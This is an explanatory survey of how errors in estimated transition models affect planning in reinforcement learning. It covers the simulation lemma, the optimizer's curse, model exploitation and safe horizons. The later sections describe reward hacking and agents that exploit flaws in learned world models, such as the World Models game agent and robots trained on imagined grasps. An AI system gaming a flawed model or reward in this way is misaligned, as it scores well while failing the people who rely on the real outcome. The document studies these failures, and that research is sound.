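At γ = 0.99, the planner calculates a value of 100 for fast running, but the true value is 16.81. Slow running would have earned 80, so choosing fast running loses about 63. The old bound of 495 is almost five times the highest possible value.

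For very small errors, however, the two bounds nearly agree. If the true p were 0.001, the old bound at γ = 0.95 would be 0.38 and the actual error 0.37. Lobel and Parr show that the old bound is the best possible straight-line approximation near ε = 0, so a small error in the probabilities can cause an error in value that grows with the square of the horizon.

The same pattern appears when a task lasts a fixed number of steps, H, with no discounting. For rewards of at most 1, *Dual-Frontier* (2026) bounds the error in value by H(H − 1)/2 times the misplaced probability. With 0.05 misplaced, this bound is 9.5 for 20 steps and 247.5 for 100 steps. Lobel and Parr's fixed-horizon bound is 7.2 and 80.1 for the same two cases.

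### From a wrong value to a wrong choice

So far the policy has been the same under both transition functions. A planner who acts on P̂ compares policies, and may pick one that is worse than the best. Let π* be the best policy under P and π̂ the plug-in policy. The loss in the real system is V(π*) − V(π̂), which is the sum of three differences:

[V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

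The value lost by following the plug-in policy π̂ instead of the best policy is the sum of three terms. The first is the amount by which the estimated transitions P̂ undervalue the best policy. The second is the best policy's value under P̂ minus that of π̂, which can't be positive because π̂ is optimal under P̂. The third is the amount by which P̂ overvalues π̂. The loss is therefore at most twice the largest error in a policy's estimated value.

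In the machine example at γ = 0.95, the first difference is 0 because the planner values slow running correctly. The second is 16 − 20 = −4 and the third is 9.74, so the three sum to the loss of 5.74. The planner's overestimate does harm only if it outweighs the real advantage of running slowly.

The loss reaches twice the error in the values only when the model undervalues the better action and overvalues the worse one. *Dual-Frontier* gives a one-step example with errors in the rewards. One action actually earns 2 and the other 0, but the model assigns 1 to both. Each value is wrong by 1, and a planner that breaks the tie in favour of the worse action loses 2.

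Losses can be even more lopsided if the reward comes only at the end of a long chain of steps. In *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process*, Li, Lan and Zhao (2022) compare taking a reward of 1 at once with starting a chain whose final reward is worth 1.01 after discounting. If every step is certain to succeed, the chain is slightly better. If each step succeeds with probability 0.99, and a failure ends the attempt with nothing, the chain is worth 0.37 with a hundred steps and 0.05 with three hundred. Li and colleagues suspect that sparse rewards make existing reinforcement learning systems fragile in the same way. But their example needs a very large final reward, about 171 after a hundred steps if γ is 0.95, so it violates the lemma's assumption that rewards are at most 1.

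### How much error the data leave

The simulation lemma gives the worst-case error in value for a known ε, but a planner with a data set usually wants to know how far the estimated value is likely to be from the true one. *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2007) derives approximate formulas for this, treating the policy as fixed in advance and the recorded transitions as random draws.

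Their formula for the variance is easiest to read for a policy that takes one action in each state:

Var V̂(s) ≈ Σ X(s, j)² · σ²(j) / N(j), summed over states j

Here X(s, j) is the expected discounted number of visits to j when starting from s. For a single step from j, σ²(j) is the variance of the sum of the reward and the discounted value of the next state. N(j) is the number of recorded steps from j. A state therefore adds a lot of uncertainty if the policy visits it often, if its outcomes differ greatly in value, or if few steps from it were recorded.

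The formula for the bias is γ²XQV + γXB. The vector B accounts for reward errors that are correlated with transition errors, and it is zero for the machine. The matrix Q multiplies the covariances of the estimated probabilities out of each state by the expected number of returns to that state. Returns matter because the planner reuses the same wrong estimate each time.

With twenty fast trials, the formulas give a bias of 2.31 and a standard deviation of 4.87 for the value of fast running. Exact calculation gives 2.46 and 5.68, so the approximation is decent even for this small sample. With two thousand trials, the formulas give 0.023 and 0.49. The bias shrinks as 1/N and the standard deviation only as 1/√N, which is why Mannor and colleagues conclude that the bias is usually the lesser problem for a fixed policy.

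Mannor and colleagues tested this on the records of a mail-order company that sold women's clothing and had to decide, every two to three weeks, which customers should get a catalogue. The data covered 1.72 million customers and 164 million observations. They sorted customers into 64 states by how recently they had bought, how many items they had bought and how much they paid per item. They treated the estimate from the full data as the truth, then split the data at random into 250 parts of about 657,000 observations each to see how much the estimates from the parts varied.

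The value of the company's existing policy, averaged over the 64 states with γ = 0.98, was $28.54 per customer in the full data. The 250 estimates averaged $28.65, so the bias was negligible, but their standard deviation was $0.97 and the 95% interval ran from $26.59 to $30.49. The average error in a transition probability was 0.0006. The rewards were also estimated, with larger errors, so the transition errors do not account for all of the spread in value. Having many customers doesn't reduce the firm's uncertainty about the average value, because every customer's forecast depends on the same estimates.

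The formulas did well in this test. At γ = 0.98, the true value fell within one estimated standard deviation about 69% of the time and within two about 96%, close to the 68% and 95% expected of a normal distribution. At γ = 0.996, the figures fell to 63% and 92%, because the terms the approximation leaves out matter more over long horizons.

In the worst case, the error as a share of the highest possible value grows in proportion to the horizon. A longer horizon raised the errors much less than that in a separate comparison with parts of about 1.6 million observations. The standard deviation was 3.6% of the value at γ = 0.5 (an effective horizon of 2 steps), 3.3% at γ = 0.98 (50 steps) and 5.3% at γ = 0.996. Customers are probably a milder case because misjudging one purchase does not wipe out all future income, as a breakdown does, and errors in different states can partly cancel.

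More data also helped less than theory predicts. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2004) reported a relative error of 6.4% with 0.66 million transitions and 2.9% with 16.26 million in *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation*, an earlier version of the study. Twenty-five times as much data should have cut the error to a fifth, but it cut it only to a little under half. In that version they kept each customer's history together and noted that the data did not come from a real Markov process.

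### How many samples are enough

Sample-size theory usually assumes a simulator that supplies samples for every state-action pair. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, proved that with S states and A actions, the plug-in policy is within η of the best policy, with high probability, once the total number of samples reaches about

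SA / ((1 − γ)³η²)

ignoring constants and logarithms. No method can do better in the worst case for η up to 1, apart from those factors.

Jamieson's *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model* first tries a more obvious argument, which requires far more data. The planner estimates every transition probability accurately enough for the simulation lemma to bound the error in every policy's value at once. Each state-action pair has up to S next states, so this takes about S²A/((1 − γ)⁴η²) samples. For a model the size of ICU-Sepsis, with 716 states and 25 actions, that is about 2 trillion samples when γ = 0.95 and η = 1, compared with about 143 million from the formula of Agarwal and colleagues.

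Finding a good policy takes fewer samples partly because the planner doesn't need each probability, only the average value of the next state under the best policy, which is one number per state-action pair instead of 716. Using the variance of the next state's value instead of its full range reduces the number of samples by a further factor of 1/(1 − γ). The variance of the whole discounted return is at most about 1/(1 − γ)², so the value can't vary by the full horizon at every step.

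The plug-in policy makes the proof difficult. The planner chooses it using the same samples that determine its estimated value, so the usual statistical bounds for a fixed policy do not apply. Agarwal and colleagues solve this with an auxiliary MDP in which one state is absorbing, meaning that the process never leaves it. The auxiliary MDP's values do not depend on the samples from that state, so the usual bounds apply to those samples. Their theorem covers values of η up to 1/√(1 − γ), and Zurek and Chen later removed this limit.

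As a result, the planner can sometimes find a good policy before there are enough data to estimate P itself. In the example above, this happens when the tolerance η is at least about 3.3, because the formula then requires fewer samples per state-action pair than there are possible next states. That tolerance is large, since the highest possible value is 20. At η = 1 the formula requires about 8,000 samples per pair, while the sepsis records contain fewer than 13 on average. The number of samples required also rises steeply with the horizon, increasing 125-fold when γ goes from 0.95 to 0.99.

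These are worst-case numbers, and an easy problem needs much less data. With p = 0.05, the planner chooses the right speed 95% of the time after sixty fast trials. If p were 0.0175, much closer to the threshold of 0.013, running fast would be worth 15, only 1 less than running slowly. The planner would then need about 2,400 trials to be as reliable.

### When errors do little harm

Repeating the first step of the lemma's proof at every later state leads to an exact equation for the value error, which Jamieson also derives:

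V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ X̂(s, j) · Σ [P(s′ | j) − P̂(s′ | j)] V(s′)

The outer sum runs over states j and the inner sum over next states s′, with the policy choosing the action in each j. X̂(s, j) is the discounted number of visits to j under P̂. An error has no effect on a policy's value if it is in a state that the policy never visits, or if it only shifts probability between next states of equal value.

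Suppose the machine can break in two ways, through its motor or its belt, each with probability 0.025, and neither can be repaired. An estimate that assigns all of the breakdown probability to the motor has an L1 error of 0.05. The old bound on the resulting value error is 9.5 and the tight bound is 6.4, but the actual error is zero because a machine with a broken belt has the same value as one with a broken motor.

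A model can have badly wrong probabilities and still lead to the right decision. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls two models *value equivalent*, for a given set of policies and functions, if they produce the same Bellman updates, meaning the same results when the planner computes one step of the recursion for values. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) builds on this idea by requiring only that a model give every policy under consideration the same value as the real environment does. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2023) restates the main consequence, that a policy optimal in such a model is also optimal in the real environment.

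For example, suppose a model in which the machine never breaks but a fast step earns only 0.513. Running fast is then worth 0.513 × 20 = 10.26, which is its true value, and running slowly is worth 16. This model is as good as P for choosing between the two speeds, but that depends on the reward. If the price of output rises so that a fast step earns 1.4, the true value of running fast is 14.36, still less than 16. A planner who adds the extra 0.4 to the model's reward computes 18.26 and switches to running fast.

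The 2020 paper argues that when a model is too simple to represent everything, its designer should fit it to the quantities that planning will use. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) reaches a similar view from Lobel and Parr's result. Their bound is tight, so a sharper analysis can't improve it, and the paper argues that improvement has to come from changing what the model is trained to get right.

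Errors are also less serious if nearby states have similar values. The L1 distance ignores how close two states are. If a shop sells 11 units every day and the manager's estimate is 10, the two distributions have no overlap, so the L1 distance takes its maximum value of 2 and the simulation lemma gives a useless bound. *Model approximation* (2024), a set of lecture notes, instead uses the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In this example, the distance is one unit of stock. The notes show that the manager's loss is at most 2γ/(1 − γ)² times this distance, times a cost per unit that combines the purchase price with the larger of the storage and shortage costs. This bound still grows with the square of the horizon, and the multiplier is 760 at γ = 0.95, but a small error in demand now gives a smaller bound than a large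 one.

In some systems, one of the two horizon factors is small. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) considers systems without randomness in which one step, including the policy's reaction, multiplies the gap between two nearby states by at most k. If γk is below 1, the value error is at most a constant times the one-step error times 1/((1 − γ)(1 − γk)). With γ = 0.95, the factor 1/(1 − γk) is 1.9 when k is 0.5, because old errors fade, and 20 when k is 1. The bound no longer applies once k exceeds about 1.05, because gaps can then grow faster than discounting reduces their effect.

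The most favourable results come from control problems where the planner can adjust the action by arbitrarily small amounts. In *linear quadratic control*, the next state is a linear function of the present state and the action plus random noise, and the cost is quadratic in both. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) proves that if the error in the linear coefficients is at most a small e, the plug-in policy loses only an amount proportional to e². A small error in the coefficients moves the policy slightly away from the optimum, and the cost is flat near its minimum. The machine example has no such flat region because the operator has to choose one of two speeds.

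In a simple example, a room's temperature is x degrees from its target. At each step, a planner applies a correction u, and the remaining deviation carries over to the next step with some added noise. The penalty for each step is x² + u². The best policy corrects about 62% of the deviation. A planner who wrongly believes that deviations grow by 10% per step corrects 70% and incurs a penalty 1.3% higher than necessary. Doubling the error to 20% raises the excess to 5.2%, about four times as much.

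However, the guarantee holds only for small errors. A planner who believed that deviations vanish by themselves would never correct them, and the average cost would grow without limit. Mania and colleagues compare the plug-in policy with a robust one by Dean and colleagues, whose guaranteed loss is proportional to e instead of e². The robust policy does worse when e is very small, but it is guaranteed to keep the system stable under much larger errors.

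## Why does choosing the best policy under the estimate make matters worse?

The plug-in policy can rank first under P̂ because it is good or because its estimated value is too high, and the planner cannot tell which from the values under P̂. The more policies the planner compares, the greater the chance that a bad one has an estimate that is too high. The estimate for the policy the planner picks is too high on average, even if the estimate for every policy is right on average.

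### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) called this effect the *optimizer's curse* in a paper on decision analysis, the formal comparison of options by their estimated value. In their simplest example, three options each have a true value of 0, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. With ten options, the average shortfall is 1.54.

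Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the average disappointment is never negative. Write v for true values and v̂ for estimates. Let i* be the option with the highest estimate and i′ the option with the highest true value. Then v̂(i*) is at least v̂(i′), and v(i*) is at most v(i′), so

v̂(i*) − v(i*) ≥ v̂(i′) − v(i′)

The right-hand side averages zero because which option is truly best does not depend on the estimates. The left-hand side, the disappointment, therefore averages zero or more.

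The curse weakens when the options' true values differ, but less than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler published a correction in 2007 after a reader found an error in their simulation. When the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported, even though the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time.

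Shared errors also weaken the bias. Suppose that two options are equally good and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the errors always coincide, this falls to 50% and the bias disappears. Two policies that differ in only one state of an MDP share many of their errors, which limits the bias from choosing between them. But an MDP has many policies to choose from. Thirty states with two actions each allow more than a billion deterministic policies.

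### Ten fast settings

Suppose the machine has ten fast settings instead of one. Each earns 1 per step and has a true p of 0.05, and the operator runs twenty trials at each. The discount factor is still 0.95, and slow running is still worth 16.

| | One fast setting | Ten fast settings |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that some setting shows no failures | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| Highest estimated value of fast running, on average | 12.7 | 19.9 |
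| True value of fast running | 10.26 | 10.26 |
| Average loss from following the plug-in policy | 2.06 | 5.68 |

With ten settings, the planner almost always finds one that has never failed, values it at 20 and runs it. The operator loses almost three times as much as with one setting, despite having collected ten times as much data. Selection causes only part of the overestimate. Sampling error alone raises the average estimate for a single setting to 12.7, and picking the highest of ten adds another 7.2.

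More trials help, but the planner needs more of them when it chooses among several settings than when it has only one. With sixty trials of each setting, the chance that at least one shows no failure falls only to 38%, compared with 5% for a single setting.

The same mechanism can make the planner miss a good option. If one of the ten settings has a true p of 0.01, it is worth 16.81 and the planner should choose it. That setting will probably show no failures in twenty trials, but so will about three of the other nine. A planner that breaks ties at random picks the good setting only 23% of the time.

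Knowing how the settings relate would help much more. If the operator knew that all ten settings had the same p, the planner could pool the 200 trials, and the chance of wrongly choosing fast running would fall to about 0.2%.

In a larger MDP, the planner repeats this selection in every state, because the Bellman equation takes the maximum over actions in each one. An inflated value in one state then raises the values of the states that lead to it. This probably happened in the sepsis model, where achievable survival rose when the designers allowed rarer treatments.

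### When two transition functions rank policies differently

The optimizer's curse describes what happens on average when errors are random. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* leaves probability out and considers any two transition functions, whatever the source of the difference between them. It calls P and P̂ *exploitable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

V(π) > V(π′) under P, and V̂(π′) > V̂(π) under P̂

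with the same reward and discount factor in both cases. This reversed ranking is what the paper means by *model exploitation*. For the machine with one fast setting, p = 0.05 and p̂ = 0 are exploitable, because slow running is better under P and fast running is better under P̂.

A wrong estimate does not always reverse the ranking of policies. If a policy runs the machine fast with probability θ at each step and slowly otherwise, its value is (0.8 + 0.2θ)/(0.05 + 0.95θp). This value falls as θ rises if p is above 1/76, and rises with θ if p is below 1/76. These policies therefore rank in the same order under an estimate of 0.10 as under the true value of 0.05. The paper calls two such transition functions *equivalent*. It calls a transition function *trivial* if every policy has the same value under it.

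By the main theorem, any two transition functions that are neither trivial nor equivalent are exploitable if the set of policies the planner can choose from contains an open subset. A set contains an open subset if it includes some policy and every policy that differs from it by small enough changes to the action probabilities.

The proof compares the small policy change that raises V fastest with the one that raises V̂ fastest. If the directions of these changes differ at any policy in the open subset, some adjustment to that policy raises V and lowers V̂. A small step forwards and a small step backwards along that adjustment give two policies that rank in opposite orders under P and P̂. If instead the directions agree throughout the subset, they agree for all policies, because values are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities, and such functions cannot agree in a small region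 and differ elsewhere. P and P̂ are then equivalent.

Equivalence is easily broken, as a second fast setting shows. Suppose settings A and B both have a true p of 0.05, but the estimate is 0.10 for A and 0.05 for B.

| Policy | True value | Value under P̂ |
|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 16 | 16 |
| A with probability 0.10 at each step, otherwise slow | 14.98 | 13.78 |
| B with probability 0.15 at each step, otherwise slow | 14.53 | 14.53 |

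P̂ puts the last two policies in the wrong order, even though its only error is to overstate the risk. The plug-in policy, which always runs slowly, is still the right one.

Reversals also occur among policies that a competent planner would consider. The theorem covers the set of policies whose value is within any fixed distance of the best, and the set of policies that nearly always take the same action in each state. Both sets contain open subsets, because a policy strictly inside either limit stays inside it after a small enough change. In the example, reducing the probabilities to 0.01 for A and 0.015 for B gives policies with true values of 15.89 and 15.83, and their order under P̂ is still reversed. Both are within 0.2 of the best value, and both run the machine slowly at least 98.5% of the time.

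### How far a finite choice of policies helps

The reversal does not occur when the planner considers only the three deterministic policies (slow, A and B). Their true values are 16, 10.26 and 10.26, and their estimated values are 16, 6.90 and 10.26. The estimate ranks B above A, although their true values are equal, but it still ranks slow first.

With finitely many policies, there is a smallest non-zero difference between two true values. If the error in every policy's value is less than half that difference, the estimate cannot rank a worse policy above a better one. But the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so the smallest difference can be tiny. Large errors can mislead the planner even when it compares only two policies, as they do when p̂ = 0.

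*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) proves a stronger result for wrong rewards. For any reward and any finite set of policies, there is a second, non-trivial reward that ranks the policies differently without reversing the order of any two. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a minor condition missing from the original statement and shows that the result has no counterpart for transition functions.

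The counterexample has two states and three policies. One policy earns 1 per step in both states, another earns nothing in either, and the third earns 1 in one state and nothing in the other. The third policy always ranks between the other two, so every transition function puts the three in the same order. This disproves the general guarantee, because no second transition function can rank them differently, safely or otherwise. The failure is harmless, since exploitation is also impossible in such a case. The paper leaves open which finite sets of policies and which tasks would allow a guarantee.

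### Exploitation and reward hacking

The definition of exploitation is modelled on Skalse and colleagues' definition of *reward hacking*, in which a program scores well on the reward it was given but badly on the reward its designer intended. They call two rewards hackable if some pair of policies ranks in opposite orders under them. In their example, a person values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but rewards a robot only for cleaning the attic. Cleaning the attic alone is then better than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen under the written reward, but worse under the true one.

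For any reversal that a wrong transition function causes, some wrong reward would cause the same reversal under the true P, so exploitation can be recast as reward hacking. One such reward assigns to each state and action the number of discounted visits that the wrongly favoured policy makes minus the number that the other policy makes. In the machine example, fast running makes 10.26 visits to the working state and 9.74 to the broken one, and slow running makes 20 to the working state. The new reward is therefore 10.26 for a fast step on a working machine, 9.74 for a fast step on a broken one and −20 for a slow step. Fast running then has a return of about 200 and slow running has −400. Nobody would write such a reward, so the result concerns only rankings and does not imply that bad estimates and badly written rewards lead to similar mistakes in practice.

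Not every error in the reward can be reproduced by an error in the transition function. Suppose the true reward function gives a reward only for pressing the left-hand button, whatever the state, and a faulty version gives one only for pressing the right-hand button. The faulty version reverses the ranking of the policies "always left" and "always right". No error in the transition function could do this, because the next state does not affect the reward either policy receives.

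### Does a reversed ranking matter?

The reversal between settings A and B would do no harm, because a planner looking for the best policy would choose neither. Skalse and colleagues concede a similar point about their own definition, which they call arguably too strict, because a policy that looks bad but is good will rarely come up during optimisation, so a reversal involving one matters little. They also stress that hackability by no means guarantees hacking.

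Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reject the ordering-based definition as too restrictive. They start from a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving, under which the written reward and the true reward are correlated. They define hacking as optimising the written reward and getting a policy with less true reward than the base policy. Applying the same test to transition errors gives sensible results in the machine example. If the factory has always run its machine slowly, a planner with p̂ = 0 leaves the factory worse off, so this counts as exploitation. The error about setting A does not count, because the factory still runs the machine slowly.

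The theorem establishes that reversed pairs exist, but not how often a planner will meet one. The optimizer's curse partly fills this gap. A planner picks the policy with the highest estimated value, so it is most likely to pick the policies that P̂ overvalues most. With ten settings, for example, an average of only 36% show no failures, yet the planner picks one of these 99% of the time.

### The safe horizon

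*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* introduces a tolerance ε to separate small reversals from large ones. Two transition functions are *ε-exploitable* if, for some pair of policies, one policy is better by more than ε under the first function and the other is better by more than ε under the second. For the machine with p̂ = 0, slow running is better by 5.74 under P and fast running is better by 4 under P̂, so P and P̂ are ε-exploitable for every ε below 4.

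This version does allow a guarantee. Let h be the effective horizon, and let δ be the largest amount of probability that P̂ puts on the wrong next states for any state and action. If P and P̂ disagree about a pair by more than ε each way, the errors in the two policies' values add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them exceeds ε. The tight simulation lemma limits each error to h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ) when rewards lie between 0 and 1. A disagreement of that size is therefore impossible as long as this limit is no greater than ε, which is the case whenever h is at most

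H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

The paper calls H the *safe horizon*. With δ = 0.05 and ε = 1, it is (2 + √80)/2, or about 5.5 steps, but the machine's planner uses 20. Planning 20 steps ahead with the same tolerance would require δ to be at most 1/361, so each breakdown probability would have to be estimated to within about 0.003. A simpler rule, √(ε/δ), gives a more cautious 4.5 steps.

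No larger horizon is safe in general. Suppose two settings both earn 1 per step, but one never breaks the machine and the other breaks it with probability δ. If the estimate attributes the risk to the wrong setting, the difference in value equals the limit exactly under both functions. Most errors are less damaging. The paper compares the formula with two exploitable pairs of transition functions in an MDP with three states and γ = 0.9. It considers only policies that choose the first action with the same probability in every state. The largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the formula allowed for 8.79 and 8.52.

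The theorem uses the same discount factor for planning and for judging the outcome, so a short horizon is safe only if later rewards really don't matter. At an effective horizon of 5.5, running the machine fast is the better choice even when p is 0.05, because a breakdown loses less reward when the future is discounted more heavily. Fast running is then the better choice under both P and P̂. But if the factory's actual horizon is 20, a planner that shortens its horizon to 5.5 will still run the machine fast and lose 5.74.

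### Planning with a shorter horizon

Even so, planning over a shorter horizon can improve results when the goal remains long-term. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) distinguish the discount factor that defines the task from the one the planner uses. If P̂ were exact, lowering the planner's discount factor could save computing time but could also make the policy worse, and it could never make it better. They show that when P̂ comes from limited data, lowering it can produce a better policy.

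The experiment used 1,000 random MDPs with ten states and two actions. Each action in each state led to five possible next states with random probabilities, and average rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1. The task's discount factor was 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps. For each MDP, 1,000 data sets were generated at each of four sizes, containing 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random actions. Plug-in policies were then computed with planning discount factors from 0 to 0.99, and each policy was scored in the true MDP with a discount factor of 0.99.

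The loss was typically high for very short and very long planning horizons and lowest in between. The best planning discount factor rose with the amount of data, but on average it stayed below 0.65 even with 50 runs. That corresponds to an effective horizon of less than three steps, in a task where rewards over a hundred steps count.

Jiang and colleagues explain this by counting the policies that, for a given reward, would be optimal under at least one transition function. The planner can choose only among these. With a discount factor of 0, only the immediate reward matters, so there is just one such policy if there are no ties. As the discount factor rises, the number never falls, and eventually almost all deterministic policies are counted. For the machine, fast running is the only candidate when the discount factor is below 0.2, because it is then optimal even if it is certain to cause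 a breakdown. With fewer candidates, it is less likely that one looks best because of a lucky estimate. Similarly, testing two fast settings instead of ten would reduce the chance that at least one has a flawless record from 99% to 59%.

Their theorem bounds the loss by a sum of two terms. With γ for the planning discount factor, γ₀ for the task's, rewards between 0 and 1, and n samples per state-action pair, it is

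(γ₀ − γ)/((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)) + 2/(1 − γ)² · √(log(2SAN/α)/(2n))

N is the number of candidate policies at γ, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − α. The first term is the loss from short-sighted planning, which falls as γ rises. The second is the loss from estimation error, which rises with γ and falls with more data.

The bound explains the direction of the effect but is far too loose for choosing a horizon. In *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) calculated it for MDPs of the same kind. They found that using the bound to choose a discount factor gives 0 below about 50,000 samples and the task's own discount factor above about 900,000. The experiments showed a U shape with only 50 to 500 recorded steps in total.

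To set the horizon in practice, Jiang and colleagues tried *cross-validation*. They split the data into three parts, computed policies from two of them and scored the policies on the third. Averaged over 10,000 random MDPs, this came close to the best fixed discount factor at every sample size. It would not have helped the machine's operator, though, because if twenty trials contain no failure, no part of them does either.

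The effect also appears when a planner has an accurate simulator instead of recorded data but can use only a limited number of simulated runs from each state. Jiang and colleagues tested such a planner on RockSample, a benchmark whose episodes usually last hundreds of steps. It earned the most reward when it looked an intermediate number of steps ahead, and the best depth increased as they raised the number of runs from 5,000 to 100,000.

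### When a shorter horizon backfires

Short horizons work well in the random MDPs because no action does lasting damage. Each action can lead to five of the ten states, so a poor choice soon stops mattering. With the machine, however, all the harm from running fast comes later. If the planner uses γ = 0.8 while the task's discount factor remains 0.95, it will choose fast running whenever p̂ is below 0.0625, which includes one failure in twenty trials. The chance of a wrong choice then rises from 36% to 74%.

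*Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares remedies and reaches a compatible conclusion. It recommends a lower discount factor for balancing goals on different timescales, but favours planning with randomised policies for avoiding a catastrophic outcome. Arumugam and colleagues tested a form of the second remedy, in which the planner assumes it will take a random action some fraction of the time. On the random MDPs, a moderate amount of randomness worked best, and the best amount fell as data accumulated, which mirrors the result for the discount factor.

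A lower discount factor also treats well-tested and barely tested actions alike. *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) shows that it acts like a prior belief that is stronger for estimates based on more data. For the machine, planning with γ = 0.8 instead of 0.95 is the same as adding a 16% chance at every step that the process ends. This amounts to adding about four imaginary breakdowns for a setting with 20 recorded trials and 375 for one with 2,000, although the estimate based on 2,000 trials needs the least correction. Rathnam and colleagues propose adjusting each state-action pair separately instead.

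Recent experiments with neural networks that predict the effects of actions also favour moderate horizons. *HaM-World* (2026) varied only the planning horizon on four control tasks, with a planner that observed the real state and replanned after every step. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, the return on three tasks was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the standard setting of 6. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), five-step predictions reliably ranked an expert's actions above random ones only when the target was within five to ten steps.

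Such results do not prove that errors in the predicted transitions are the cause. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of one model on a task called TwoRoom. The two with the most accurate one-step predictions did worse than random actions when planning over the longer of two horizons. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) found that a released model's prediction error grew slowly. After 75 steps in the environment, it was 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moved. The paper identifies the objective, the score by which the planner compares predicted outcomes, as the cause. If so, a shorter horizon may help such a planner for reasons unrelated to P̂, and a more accurate P̂ would not remove the need for a shorter horizon.

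## What undesired behaviour has this produced in practice?

The best evidence that a wrong transition estimate has caused bad behaviour comes from experiments in which researchers train one policy in each of two models of an environment, keep everything else the same, and test both policies in the real system. Several robotics and language-model groups published such experiments in 2026. Hospital studies are weaker evidence because they rely on simulations and old records. Road accidents are weaker still because the manufacturer often supplies the explanation and the driving software may not contain an MDP.

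A bad outcome can also have causes other than an inaccurate transition estimate. If a robot drops a cup, it may have a wrong estimate of how cups slip, its cameras may have given the wrong position for the cup, its reward may count a brief touch as success, or its training records may leave out something that the people who made them could see.

### Early cases in simulators

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved the bodies and controllers of virtual creatures in a physics simulator, selecting those that moved best. He warned that evolution would exploit any bug that added energy to the simulation, even a rounding error. He also had to stop land creatures from scoring well by falling over, but this was a fault in the reward, since real bodies fall too. Sims did not use an MDP, and his creatures never left the simulator, so the link to transition estimates is an analogy in which the physics code stands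 in for P̂.

In 1995, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey used a small wheeled robot to test controllers evolved in a simulator. The controllers worked best when the simulator's noise roughly matched the robot's. Controllers evolved with too little noise relied on regularities that real sensors do not provide, and those evolved with too much could rely on the noise itself.

Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) describes the best-known case with a learned model. The task was a video game in which monsters shoot fireballs and the player earns reward for every step survived, up to 2,100 steps. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network on recordings of random play to predict how the game continues, then trained an agent entirely inside those predictions. In some runs, the agent moved in ways that kept the predicted monsters from ever firing.

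A setting called temperature controlled how random the predictions were. At a temperature of 0.1, the agent survived 2,086 steps on average in the learned game but only 193 in the real one, slightly fewer than the 210 that random actions achieved. At 1.15, it survived 918 steps in the learned game and 1,092 in the real one. Survival earned the same reward in both games, so the failure at 0.1 came from the predicted dynamics.

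Transition errors and reward errors are not always easy to separate. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) describes a shooting game in which firing gives a reward of −1 and hitting a target gives 10, or 20 for a hit in the middle. One model predicts each pixel from a small patch of the previous image. The patch is too small to show both the top of a target and a bullet underneath it, so the model generates garbled targets that never appear in the real game. A reward function that is perfectly accurate in the real game can still assign any value to such an image. In Talvitie's experiments, planning with a perfect reward function could fail catastrophically for this reason.

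### Robots trained inside generated video

A *video world model* is a neural network that takes a robot's camera image and its next movements and generates video of what would follow. A policy can be trained in the generated video, with a second network, the success classifier, detecting whether the task succeeded. The video model serves as P̂ and the classifier supplies the reward, although the robot has only camera images, not the full state that an MDP assumes.

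*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a generated video in which a robot grasps an object, next to a recording of the real attempt, which failed. The paper gives two reasons such errors grow. The model generates each stretch of video from its own previous output, so early mistakes carry forward. Training also changes the policy, which starts making movements missing from the model's training data. If the classifier counts an imaginary grasp as a success, training reinforces the movements that led to it.

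In *GroundedDream*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much these errors hurt performance on a real two-armed robot in four tasks: righting a bottle, picking up a pen, stacking cups and inserting a test tube. For each task, they built two video models from the same 80 recorded attempts, a plain one and one with extra training that compared its videos with recordings of what the same actions had really done. They then trained the same starting policy in each model, with the same success classifier and number of updates.

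Out of 200 real attempts each, the starting policy succeeded in 62 (31%), the policy trained in the plain model in 78 (39%) and the policy trained in the corrected model in 102 (51%). Training in the plain model therefore helped, but the model's errors kept the success rate 12 percentage points below that of the policy trained in the corrected model.

Only the video model differed, so the transition estimate is the likely cause. The classifier may also have contributed, because it had to judge generated images and may have made more mistakes on those from the plain model. If so, some of the loss came from reward errors caused by the transition errors, as in Talvitie's game.

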